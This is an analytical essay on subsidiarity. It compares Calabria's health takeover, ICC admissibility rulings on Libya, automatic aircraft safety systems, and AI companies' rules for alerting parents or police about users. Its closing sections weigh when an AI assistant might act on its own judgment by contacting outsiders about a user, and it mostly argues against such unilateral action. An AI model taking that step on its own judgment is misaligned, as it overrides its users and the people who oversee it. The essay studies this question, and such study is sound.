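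The region did not regain full freedom either. On 3 August the State-Regions Conference cleared a recovery plan for 2026 to 2028, and the cabinet approved it soon afterwards. *Sanità in Calabria, via libera al Piano di rientro 2026-2028* (Calabrò, 2026) described the plan as a path back to ordinary management. Calabria now makes its own health decisions within limits agreed with the national government. A gradual return seems sensible after fifteen years, since patients would suffer if the region regained full control suddenly and then relapsed. But the lighter controls can last. Campania had met the minimum in all three areas of care by 2023 and had run surpluses for six years, yet it still had a recovery plan in February 2026.

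The early signs for Calabria are poor. Quotidiano Sanità's *Calabria. La fine del commissariamento che non guarisce la sanità* (November 2026) put the health deficit at €132.6 million, 152 per cent higher than in 2024. That implies a 2024 deficit of about €53 million, less than half of Martino's figure, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. The article also reports that nobody has yet shown that the accounts from 2013 to 2021, when a commissioner was in place throughout, follow on properly from one year to the next.

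### Did the region stay weak, or did the takeover keep it weak?

One explanation for such a long takeover is that Calabria never became able to manage alone. Its care outside hospitals still scored 20 points below the minimum in 2023, and its deficit kept returning. The government could hardly hand essential services back to a region that could not provide them. On this view, the region's deeper problems prolonged the takeover. Campania's record supports this view, because its improvement under the same kind of national plan shows that national control does not always weaken regions.

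The other explanation is that the takeover helped to keep Calabria weak. Officials who do not make the difficult decisions get little practice at them, much as people may lose skills when they leave a task to an AI system. Regional politicians can blame the commissioner for bad care, and the commissioner does not need their voters' support. The financial rules can also do harm. A mental health clinic that cannot replace a retiring psychiatrist saves money but treats fewer patients, which would fit the fall in Calabria's score for care outside hospitals. The state of the accounts is even harder to blame on the region alone, because tracking the money was central to the commissioner's task.

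Martino's study cannot settle whether the takeover helped Calabria. It compares regions with recovery plans, whether or not they had a commissioner, and does not try to separate the effects of the plans from those of the pandemic, poverty or local management. Nobody can observe how Calabria would have done without the takeover, and regions with the worst problems are likely to have the longest takeovers even if takeovers help. The most plausible reading is that Calabria began weak and that national control did too little to change this, which is still a serious criticism of the takeover. A commissioner who balances the books but trains nobody fails Benedict XVI's standard of emancipation.

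If the region is simply weak, the government should stay and do more. But if the takeover is part of the cause of the failure, staying longer will make things worse. The government should then return some tasks early to give the region practice, perhaps starting with those where a mistake would do least harm. A government that has been in charge for years has an obvious reason to blame the region's weakness, because otherwise it is partly responsible for the failure.

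Article 8 would handle this better if it required the cabinet to set, on the day it took over, a standard for handing back control, and to justify any extension before an independent body. In Calabria this would have forced a debate by 2020, when the deficit fell below the 5 per cent level that by itself makes a recovery plan compulsory. Someone would have had to decide whether a region with a smaller deficit but failing care should get its health service back. The answer might well have been no, but the government would have had to explain what it planned to do differently over the next few years.

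## The International Criminal Court and Libya: an outside court judges whether national courts have failed

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It is an outside body rather than a higher one, because it does not hear appeals from national courts. If a country objects that it is already dealing with a suspect, ICC judges must weigh the evidence and publish their reasons before the Court can try him. Italy's cabinet, by contrast, could take over Calabria's health service without first proving anything to a judge.

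Under the International Criminal Court's rule of complementarity, states have the first right and duty to prosecute, and the Court acts only where they fail to. An early ICC paper on complementarity quotes the Court's first prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, who said in 2003 that having no trials in The Hague "would be a major success" if the reason was that national courts were working.

In 2013, the same three judges applied the rule to two figures from Libya's fallen regime, less than five months apart. They kept the case against Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the dictator Muammar Gaddafi, but left the case against Abdullah al-Senussi, the dictator's intelligence chief, to Libya.

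### What the judges ask, and in what order

Under the Court's founding treaty (*Rome Statute Art. 17*), a case is "inadmissible", meaning the Court may not try it, if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. The same applies if the state has investigated and decided not to prosecute.

The judges first ask whether the state is investigating or prosecuting the same person for substantially the same conduct. If so, they then ask whether the state is unwilling or unable to carry out those proceedings genuinely. A state that does nothing therefore fails the first part of the test, and the judges don't have to decide whether it was unwilling or unable to act.

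*Jurisdiction, Admissibility and Applicable Law*, the part of the treaty that contains Article 17, gives three signs that a state is unwilling:

- It is holding the proceedings, or decided not to prosecute, in order to shield the person from criminal responsibility.
- It has delayed without justification, in a way that does not fit an intention to bring the person to justice.
- Its proceedings are not independent or impartial, and the way it conducts them does not fit that intention either.

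A state counts as unable to try a case only if its national justice system has totally or substantially collapsed or is "unavailable" and, as a result, the state cannot get hold of the accused or the necessary evidence, or cannot otherwise carry out the proceedings. A country whose courthouses had been destroyed but which could still hold the trial would keep its case.

Article 17 sets a sufficiency test for national courts and does not compare them with the ICC. The Court therefore cannot take a case on the grounds that its judges are more experienced or its arrangements for witnesses are safer. The judges in the Gaddafi case even measured Libya's ability by Libyan law rather than by the Court's own procedures.

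### Why the Court kept Gaddafi's case

Libya had not joined the ICC, but the United Nations Security Council referred the country to the Court on 26 February 2011, while security forces were shooting at protesters. Saif al-Islam Gaddafi held no official post, but the Court's arrest warrant alleged that he had used his control over the security forces to have hundreds of civilians killed and persecuted. A militia from the city of Zintan captured him that November, and in May 2012 Libya's new government told the Court that it was investigating him itself.

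The ICC's *Decision on the admissibility of the case against Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi* (2013) allowed Libya's case to differ from the Court's. Libya did not have to investigate exactly the same killings, because the ones in the Court's case were only samples of a wider course of conduct. It also did not matter that Libyan law had no offence of crimes against humanity, since a murder charge can cover the same acts. The judges would not consider whether the evidence was strong enough to convict him, because they only had to decide whether Libya was investigating.

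Libya sent summaries of witness evidence, three full statements, flight records and transcripts of eight intercepted conversations. One witness described Gaddafi ordering guards to kill three young captives who were kneeling with their hands tied. The judges accepted that an investigation was under way, but the material dealt with scattered parts of the case, such as the arrival of troops at one airport and the arrest of journalists, and they could not determine the "actual contours" of what Libya was investigating. Libya conceded that its samples covered only one of the Court's murder allegations and fewer than half of its persecution allegations.

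Libya had to prove that it was doing its job, which reverses Follesdal's presumption in favour of the lower body. One practical reason is that only Libya knew what its prosecutors had done. But Libya complained that it had to match a case whose file it could not see. It offered to let the judges inspect its own file in Tripoli, and the Court's prosecutor suggested giving Libya more time. The judges replied that Libya had already had three chances to submit evidence, and that more evidence on this point would not change the result because Libya also failed the second step.

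Their reasons on that step were stronger. Eighteen months after Gaddafi's capture, the government had still not managed to get him out of the militia's hands. Libya told the judges that its law did not allow a trial in absentia when the accused person's whereabouts in the country were known, so it could not try Gaddafi without him present. Prosecutors had also been unable to interview two witnesses in detention centres that the government did not control, and Libya had no evidence of a working witness protection programme. Nobody had agreed to be Gaddafi's lawyer, and the government was asking the bar associations of Tunisia and Egypt for help.

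The judges found that Libya's justice system was unavailable for this case, not that it had collapsed. They therefore did not need to decide whether Libya was unwilling to prosecute Gaddafi or whether he would have had a fair trial.

Libya appealed. The ICC (2014) announced on 21 May that its Appeals Chamber had upheld the decision, with Judge Anita Ušacka dissenting. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *Gaddafi ICC trial to go ahead, say appeals judges* (2014), the majority saw no error in the finding that Libya had not proved it was investigating the same case.

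### Why it left al-Senussi to Libya

Libya made its challenge over al-Senussi in April 2013, and this time it could show much more.

| | Saif al-Islam Gaddafi | Abdullah al-Senussi |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged crimes | Murder and persecution across Libya, from 15 to at least 28 February 2011 | Murder and persecution in Benghazi, from 15 to at least 20 February 2011 |
| Who held him | A militia in Zintan | The government, in Tripoli |
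| Stage of the Libyan case | Investigation | Before a court that decides on charges |
| First ruling | May 2013: the ICC keeps the case | October 2013: the ICC leaves the case to Libya |
| Appeal | May 2014: upheld by a majority | July 2014: upheld unanimously |

Fornaji (2013), in *Abdullah Senussi can be tried in Libya after all*, reports that the judges found the Libyan investigation covered the same matters as the Court's. They also cited the quantity and quality of the evidence and the start of court proceedings that September. The ICC's *Decision on the admissibility of the case against Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2013) records that on 19 September Libyan prosecutors had sent his case to the next court, along with those of 37 other former officials. The warrant for al-Senussi was also much narrower, covering one city and about six days, which probably made it easier for Libya's investigation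 to match the Court's.

Custody seems to have mattered most at the second step. Al-Senussi's lawyers objected that he had no lawyer in Libya, that his rights were being violated in other ways, and that the government did not control all its detention centres. Similar problems had counted against Libya in Gaddafi's case. But the government had al-Senussi in custody and had already brought him to court.

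Al-Senussi appealed because he wanted to go to The Hague. On 24 July 2014, the ICC's Appeals Chamber held that violations of a suspect's rights do not by themselves make a state unwilling. The test is mainly about suspects who escape justice, although a violation could be so extreme that nobody would accept the outcome as justice. The Coalition for the ICC's *Al-Senussi admissibility ruling sparks mixed reaction from civil society* reports that some human rights groups criticised the ruling because they doubted that Libya could try him fairly.

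Their worry was serious, since Libya has the death penalty and the ICC does not. Al-Senussi would have had a better trial in The Hague on almost any measure, but under Article 17 that was not a reason for the Court to take the case. States chose this rule deliberately. When they negotiated the treaty, they rejected Italy's proposal to let the Court take a case if national proceedings lacked due process. If the Court could take every case it would handle more fairly, many poor countries might be left with few trials of their own. But under the current rule, the accused bear the risk of a less fair trial, though they never agreed to it.

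### What happened to the two men

Libya never handed Saif al-Islam Gaddafi over to the ICC, which still had a warrant out for him when he died. A Libyan court sentenced him to death in his absence in 2015, according to Republic World's *Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, Son Of Late Libyan Dictator, Killed In Zintan* (2026). Amnesty International's *Libya* (2026) dates the sentence to 2017 and adds that the trial did not meet international standards and that the armed group in Zintan announced his release under an amnesty in July 2017. On 3 February 2026, four attackers reportedly entered his compound in Zintan and shot him dead, according to Chatham House's *The killing of Saif al-Islam Gaddafi* (2026).

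Al-Senussi also received a death sentence in 2015, but Libya had not carried it out by 2026.

The judges were right to doubt that Libya would soon get Gaddafi away from the militia, but the ICC could not get him either. It has no police, and the militia had detained his Court-appointed lawyer, Melinda Taylor, when she visited him in 2012. In *Gaddafi's death, the last nail in an ICC coffin* (2026), a Justice Info article, Luigi Prosperi of Utrecht University argues that the Security Council should have put pressure on the Libyan authorities after referring the country to the Court. Mark Kersten of the University of the Fraser Valley thinks the Court did not push very hard.

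European Union law would have handled this differently, at least on paper, because the Union must stay out if it would fail too. If Article 17 contained the same condition, the judges would have had to ask whether the Court could obtain Gaddafi, and in 2013 it probably could not. The condition would work badly in criminal cases, though, because a government or militia could create a legal bar to prosecution just by refusing to surrender a suspect. It seems better to let the Court claim a case it may not be able to try, but victims need to know that the claim may not lead to a trial for a long time. Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2026) reports that in July the judges confirmed charges against Khaled El Hishri, the first Libyan suspect to reach that stage in 15 years of investigation.

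### A court that judges the limits of its own power

When ICC judges decide whether a national court has failed, they also decide how much power their own court will have. *Absolutist admissibility at the ICC* argues that they have given the Court primacy over states in practice by merely asserting that domestic efforts are insufficient. The article is most critical of the Court's approach before a full investigation, when there may be no particular suspect yet. It argues that the Court then applies tests designed for later stages and leaves national prosecutors too little freedom to decide in good faith what to pursue.

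The 91-page Gaddafi decision goes through Libya's evidence document by document, so a reader can see where the judges might have gone wrong. The charge that they merely asserted their conclusion is therefore weak. However, "actual contours" is a loose standard, and a state that has honestly begun a difficult investigation could fail it.

Under the treaty, both the state and the suspect can challenge admissibility, and either side can appeal to other judges. The prosecutor argues separately from the judges and may disagree with them. In Gaddafi's case she eventually concluded that Libya appeared able to conduct the proceedings, but the judges ruled against her. Opposing sides therefore argue over whether national courts have failed, a check that an AI system would not have to face if it decided alone that a parent had failed.

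All the checks on the ICC are internal, and no other court can overrule it. The best evidence that these checks work is that the Court has ruled against itself, whereas the European Union's judges have never ruled against the Union on subsidiarity. The al-Senussi ruling was the first to leave a case to a national judiciary, as AFP reported in Capital FM (2013). One such ruling is modest evidence, because the Court had been open for more than a decade by then.

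The most recent admissibility ruling, from 2 November 2026, also concerns Libya. Osama Njeem, who allegedly ran prisons in Tripoli where guards tortured and killed detainees, argues that Libyan proceedings against him rule out a trial in The Hague. The ICC (2026) announced that it had jurisdiction but would decide on admissibility later. It gave Njeem until 29 January 2027 to submit more material and again invited Libya to respond by then.

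The judges were unwilling to treat thin evidence as immediate proof that Libya's courts had failed, although they had refused Libya a fourth chance in 2013. As a result, the victims must wait longer to learn whether the ICC may try Njeem. His challenge also shows why a suspect's preference is poor evidence of whether national courts have failed. Al-Senussi wanted to leave Libya's courts and Njeem wants to stay in them, and each may have chosen the court he feared less.

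### How far the Court may go, and when it must stop

If the Court takes a case, it fully replaces national courts, but only for one person and one course of conduct. Libya could continue to prosecute everyone else involved in the violence of 2011. It could also prosecute Gaddafi for other conduct, and in January 2013 a court in Zintan began trying him on charges of insulting the flag and endangering national security by exchanging documents with visitors from the ICC.

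Article 17 does not require the Court to try milder measures before it takes over a case. The United Nations, the European Union and several governments helped to train Libya's judges and police, but the ICC did not have to help before it claimed the right to try Gaddafi. In many situations the prosecutor must notify states before investigating and must normally defer to any that asks within a month. These requirements do not apply when the Security Council refers a country. The Court did let Libya keep Gaddafi while the judges considered its challenge, but that did not amount to help. Positive subsidiarity calls for outside bodies to help national institutions before replacing them, and by that standard Article 17 requires very little of the Court.

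It deals better with changes over time. The judges in Gaddafi's case stressed that they were ruling on the facts at the time, and they left open the possibility of a further challenge. A state or suspect can normally bring only one challenge, before the trial begins, and needs exceptional circumstances to bring another. This makes the court unlikely to hand a case back to national courts once a trial is under way, which is reasonable, since witnesses would have to start again in another court.

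Gaddafi later challenged the Court's right to try him himself, arguing that Libya had already tried him. Diplomat Magazine's *Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi’s case* (2020) reports that the Appeals Chamber unanimously rejected his argument on 9 March 2020. A national verdict blocks a second trial only when it is final, and the death sentence a Libyan court passed in his absence was not final.

A case can also return to The Hague, because the prosecutor can ask the judges to reconsider a decision to leave a suspect to his own country if new facts undermine it. Libya therefore holds al-Senussi's case on condition that it remains willing and able to deal with him. If Libya released him to protect him, the prosecutor would have a strong argument for reopening the case, but the unfairness of his trial would probably not be enough.

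## Aircraft systems that take control when the pilot does not act

Engineers have decided in advance when a computer may take control of an aircraft, because there may be no time for anyone outside the cockpit to judge whether the pilot has failed. A fighter jet in a steep dive can hit the ground in under ten seconds, whereas the ICC's judges took about a year to decide whether Libya could try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, and Garmin Autoland lands small civilian aircraft.

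Both systems follow engineered rules and do not learn from experience. OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls Autoland an "AI system", but the trade publication The Air Current describes it more exactly as deterministic, meaning it performs the same way each time within the limits of its certification.

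### The F-16's last-second pull-up

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. Such crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The US Air Force tried warnings first. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounded when there was no real danger, and pilots learned to ignore it. Extra training did not prevent the crashes either.

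Auto GCAS repeats the same steps throughout a flight:

1. The computer locates the jet on a stored map of the terrain.
2. It scans the map ahead, usually in a fan shape, and keeps the highest point in each strip of ground. This produces a side-on profile of the terrain.
3. It predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to escape now, by rolling until its wings were level and then pulling up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
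4. It compares this path with the terrain profile. If they touch at any point, it flies the escape manoeuvre and then quickly returns control to the pilot.

The computer can wait this long because it checks the escape path as well as the jet's present course. Even if a pilot dives straight at a hillside, the computer does not act while a pull-up would still clear it. Griffin and colleagues want the system to act only after the pilot can no longer avoid the crash. This is a very strict sufficiency test, since the computer must wait even if it might have flown a better recovery five seconds earlier.

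### Why avoiding interference comes before avoiding a crash

The designers ranked three requirements. First, the system must do no harm, meaning it must not cause an accident. Second, it must not interfere with the pilot's mission. Third, it must prevent collisions with the ground. When two requirements conflict, the higher one takes priority, so the system stays inactive if a pull-up might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from doing the job. For example, FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions of the software, recommends that the computer do nothing if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground.

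The system ranks the mission above preventing a crash because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and then it protects nobody. Needless pull-ups, which engineers call nuisance fly-ups, can also distract or disorient a pilot. Suppose a system that intervened more often could prevent every crash, but annoyed pilots left it on for only 80 per cent of dangerous flights. It would prevent 80 crashes in 100. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the real system can prevent 98 per cent of these fatal crashes, so it would do better if pilots left it on.

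Fighter pilots also fly close to the ground on purpose. A test engineer quoted by Airforce Technology, a defence news site, says the system must not disturb manoeuvres such as strafing runs and low-level flights.

Pilots wanted the final say as well, and early testers let them override the system at any time. A document from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes one of those testers, Mark Skoog, as saying that a 0.3-second override could lose the jet hundreds of feet of altitude, which may be more than it has left. Lockheed Martin's page describes an override on the current system, so pilots have kept some of that authority.

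### Saves, nuisances and gaps

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. In December 2026, the head of its Israeli arm said the system had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The company has an interest in the count, but the individual cases are much easier to judge than the effect of Calabria's takeover. In one case, a student pilot passed out during a training flight in Arizona. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, reports that the recovery began at 8,760 feet, with the jet travelling at 652 knots. A jet falling straight down at that speed would cover that distance in about eight seconds. The student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

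It is harder to assess how often the system intervenes when it shouldn't. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups in testing without a failure. But Lockheed Martin publishes no matching count of needless fly-ups in service. Such a count would show how well the system stays out of the pilot's way, a requirement that ranks above saving the jet.

The system also has gaps. Griffin and colleagues report that it could have prevented every past F-16 crash of this kind in which the landing gear was up, which excludes aircraft with their wheels down to land, when the pilot has to fly towards the ground. Many F-16s still lack the system, and Israel is only now about to install it. Taiwan lost an F-16V in the sea in January 2026 and then asked the US Air Force to speed up Taiwan's installation, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中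 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The two countries were still testing the software in October.

### Autoland and the silent pilot

In 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure, its pilots stopped answering the radio, and nearly four hours later it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. The Air Current reports that this accident inspired the avionics company Garmin to develop Autoland. Regulators first certified it in 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft now carry it, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026).

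A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, also lists three automatic triggers: loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight, and a long period in which the pilot does nothing. In these cases, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the aircraft first steadies itself or descends to a level where people can breathe, then checks whether the pilot responds. AOPA, an American pilots' association, says the screens show an inactive pilot the question "Are you alert?" The pilot can answer by touching a button on the panel. After an automatic activation, the British notice adds, there are two minutes to cancel before Autoland begins to fly the aircraft.

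If nobody cancels, Autoland sends a mayday message and, unless terrain is in the way, flies straight for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. It then announces "pilot incapacitation" by radio, along with the airport, the runway and the minutes left until landing. The cockpit screens switch to simple instructions for passengers, such as keeping hands and feet off the controls, and show how to speak to controllers. A pilot who recovers can cancel at any time with the red autopilot disconnect button or the autopilot button. A message then shows how to restart Autoland, in case a passenger pressed the button by mistake.

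When Autoland is in control, it cannot detect other aircraft, follow a controller's instructions or abandon a landing if the runway is blocked. Regulators accepted these limits, and lower reliability than they require of automatic landing systems on airliners, because they assumed that the pilot could not fly. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, told The Air Current that an aircraft without a working crew has little chance of a good outcome. A fairly reliable automatic landing is much better than that, but may not be better than a landing by two trained pilots who are awake.

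### Colorado, December 2025

The first real emergency put that assumption in doubt. On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. It was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. Both pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. The aircraft automatically began an emergency descent and then engaged Autoland, which landed it safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

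The pilots could have cancelled Autoland. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) prints a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. It says the pilots were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They chose to leave Autoland engaged, watch how it performed and take over if it malfunctioned. The statement also mentions the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency systems. For instance, the crew could not take back the radio and keep the automatic landing. Another pilot recorded one of the crew saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency.

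Meanwhile, Autoland kept broadcasting a message that the pilots were incapacitated. The tower treated the aircraft as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other aircraft. ABC News also reported that a pilot was incapacitated, and a correction later aired on Good Morning America.

Autoland had detected only that nobody had cancelled. It could not distinguish a pilot who was unable to act from one who had decided not to, and the legal tests have the same problem separating "cannot" from "will not". The announcement would have been true and useful if the crew had been unconscious, but here it misled controllers about who could help.

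The crew's choice looks defensible, though the account comes from their employer and they had not spoken publicly when The Air Current examined the case. The aircraft's approved manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by incapacitation, but American regulations let a pilot deviate from any rule as far as an emergency requires. Garmin told AIN (2026) that the system had performed as expected and the company was learning from the event. One improvement would be to let a conscious crew accept only part of the help, which subsidiarity also favours, since a pilot who can still talk to controllers does not need a machine to do it.

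### Five answers fixed before take-off

| Question | Auto GCAS | Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The predicted escape path touches the terrain | A button, or signs of trouble that nobody cancels |
| Who judges? | The computer, by a rule engineers set beforehand | The same, unless someone on board presses the button |
| What comes first? | Waiting until the pilot can no longer avoid the crash | Steadying or descending, a check on the pilot, time to cancel |
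| How far does it go? | One roll and pull-up | The rest of the flight, including the landing |
| When does it end? | As soon as the recovery is complete | When the pilot cancels or the aircraft stops on the runway |

Each computer determines whether it should step in, as Italy's cabinet does. This is less worrying in a cockpit because other people can examine the rule before anyone relies on it. Engineers can fly the same dive many times to check whether the pull-up comes too early. Nobody could run such tests on a council's decision to remove a child. The computer also gains nothing from staying in charge, unlike a government department.

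People remain responsible when the system takes control. The Air Current thinks the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the Colorado landing had gone wrong, even though their manual contained no warning that Autoland cannot abandon a landing.

### What is missing when an institution fails

Auto GCAS has a trigger that instruments can measure, only seconds to act, and one action that is nearly always safe. Other aircraft meet these conditions less fully. Slower ones cannot climb as steeply as a fighter, so the FAA VAIL Project gives them three possible escapes: straight ahead, left or right. Autoland has to infer from a pilot's silence that the pilot is incapacitated, and then choose among airports.

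Suppose a teacher has told the council about the hungry girl, and two weeks later nothing seems to have happened. No instrument measures neglect, so the teacher can't tell whether the council has lost the report or social workers are already visiting without telling her. Lawmakers could create a measurable trigger by setting a deadline for a reply, much as Italy's government sets one for a failing region. But a missed deadline would not show that the girl was in danger.

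A helper usually has more time as well. Two weeks is enough to ring the council again, speak to the aunt or ask a court to decide, so unless the girl is in immediate danger, the helper has much less excuse for acting on its own judgment.

The hardest problem to fix is that the girl's case has no single safe action. Pulling up is right whether the pilot has fainted or is looking at the wrong dial, but what the girl needs depends on why she is hungry. If her father has run out of money, he needs help with food. If he is withholding meals to punish her, a call to him could make things worse. Sending the report to the council again is fairly safe, but she would still be relying on a body that has not acted.

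The ranking of requirements does not carry over to the girl's case either. An F-16 pilot can be harmed by a needless pull-up as well as by a missing one, so he has good reason to accept a system that does not intervene in unclear cases. In the girl's case, most of the harm from a needless intervention would fall on her father, while the harm from a missing one would fall on her. Ranking "do not interfere" above "prevent harm" would therefore protect him by leaving her at greater risk, and if the helper were an AI assistant on the family's account, he could probably turn it off. Autoland partly avoids this problem by giving passengers their own button. The girl could tell a teacher or ring a helpline, but a six-year-old may not know that she can.

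## AI assistants: when they or their makers may contact parents, police or others

Unlike an aircraft system that can take control and fix the problem itself, an AI assistant that comes across a danger can often only tell someone. Staff at the company that runs the assistant can read a worrying conversation and contact a parent or the police. Or the model, the trained program that writes the assistant's replies, can send a message by itself through an email account or another tool that a user has given it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have staff read conversations and contact others in serious cases, but want their models not to send such messages by themselves.

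### Parents first, then the authorities

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that the company might tell the police about a user if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The company did not report users at risk of suicide, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Instead, it trained the assistant to direct them to crisis lines such as Samaritans in the UK, though it admitted that this training could weaken over a long conversation. That same week, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

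On 16 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive announced in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents. If it could not reach them, it would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. Altman thinks that conversations with AI deserve the kind of legal protection given to conversations with doctors and lawyers, and that the company should leave adults as free as possible. For teenagers, he puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

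This order of contact is close to subsidiarity because the family comes before the state. The authorities become involved only if the parents cannot be reached and the harm is imminent. A teenager in serious but less immediate danger whose parents do not answer would therefore be left with only crisis lines.

OpenAI's commitment to the last step is less clear. Altman wrote that the company "will" contact the authorities, but OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, says only that it "may" involve the police. Two weeks later, the company was still working out when and how to do so, according to OpenAI's *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of its parental controls announcement. Its fuller account of its procedures in April 2026 mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. Endo's distinction between the possibility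 of intervention and the obligation to intervene matters here, because a family cannot rely on a step the company is free to skip.

The first step also depends on a parent and teenager both agreeing to link their accounts. The parent can opt out of alerts, and the teenager can unlink the accounts, although the parent is then told. Without a link, OpenAI has no obvious way to find a parent. It also has to know that the user is a minor, so it estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and treats users as under 18 when in doubt.

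The September announcements make no exception for a parent who is causing the distress. A boy whose father beats him might write about suicide, and the alert would then go to his father. English child-care law avoids this by looking at the care a child receives, but a company that sees only one side of a conversation cannot easily do the same. The company could let teenagers name a different adult in advance, which OpenAI said in August 2025 it was exploring, with parental oversight.

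### From a flagged message to an alert

ChatGPT has too many users for people to read every conversation, so software searches for signs of danger using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), lists of banned terms and other AI models. Trained staff then review what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the software can pick up signals without fully capturing what a person intends.

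The human step matters because even an accurate detector can flag mostly harmless people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 300 million people use an assistant and 300 of them are planning an attack. A detector that caught 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other users would flag 270 attackers and about 30,000 harmless people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be dangerous. If the company sent every flag straight to the police, nearly everyone they visited as a result would be harmless, such as novelists, angry teenagers and people who had made a bad joke.

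If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a linked account, OpenAI alerts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, but does not let them read the conversation. OpenAI accepts that some of these alerts will be mistaken because it thinks alerting a parent is better than staying silent. Setting a lower bar for contacting parents than for contacting police makes sense, because a parent can usually settle a false alarm by talking to the child, while a police visit is harder to undo.

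In May 2026 the company extended the idea to adults, who must choose it for themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these steps:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the role.
2. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. It encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests how to begin.
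3. Trained staff review the conversation, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message leaves out the details of the conversation.

This measure follows subsidiarity more closely than OpenAI's others. Users can ask for help themselves before the company seeks it for them, and they choose who steps in. Goodin wanted communities to name a back-up in advance, whereas here the person in need names one. But people who live alone or have fallen out with their families may have nobody to name, and they may need the help most.

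### Tumbler Ridge

The hardest test of the rule on violence was a case in Canada. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school, and then herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) gives this account, based on police statements. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

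She had described scenes of gun violence over several days that June, setting off automated alerts, according to Israel National News, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI.

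OpenAI's threshold for going to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (1News, 2026). After the shooting, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's minister for AI that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see. The company had also told a Canadian newspaper that reporting users too readily could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. That distress matters because most of the people reported under a looser rule would never have hurt anyone.

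OpenAI's rule allowed staff to tell the police only about "imminent" danger, and that word caused much of the trouble. In June the attack was still eight months away, so a reviewer who took the word literally could have been right that nothing was about to happen. Under English child-care law, a helper can skip steps when a danger is urgent, but dangers that are not urgent still count.

There was also no step between closing the account and calling the police. After closing it, the company could no longer use it to monitor her, and nobody else had been asked to look after her or watch for danger. She used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

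Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The local police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, so a report might have told them little new. But officers who knew about the guns were also much better placed than OpenAI's staff to judge what the conversations meant. An outside body often has one piece of information while the people nearby have the rest, which is a reason to pass that piece on early and let them judge it. Telling the police is already a serious step, though, because they may come to the door armed.

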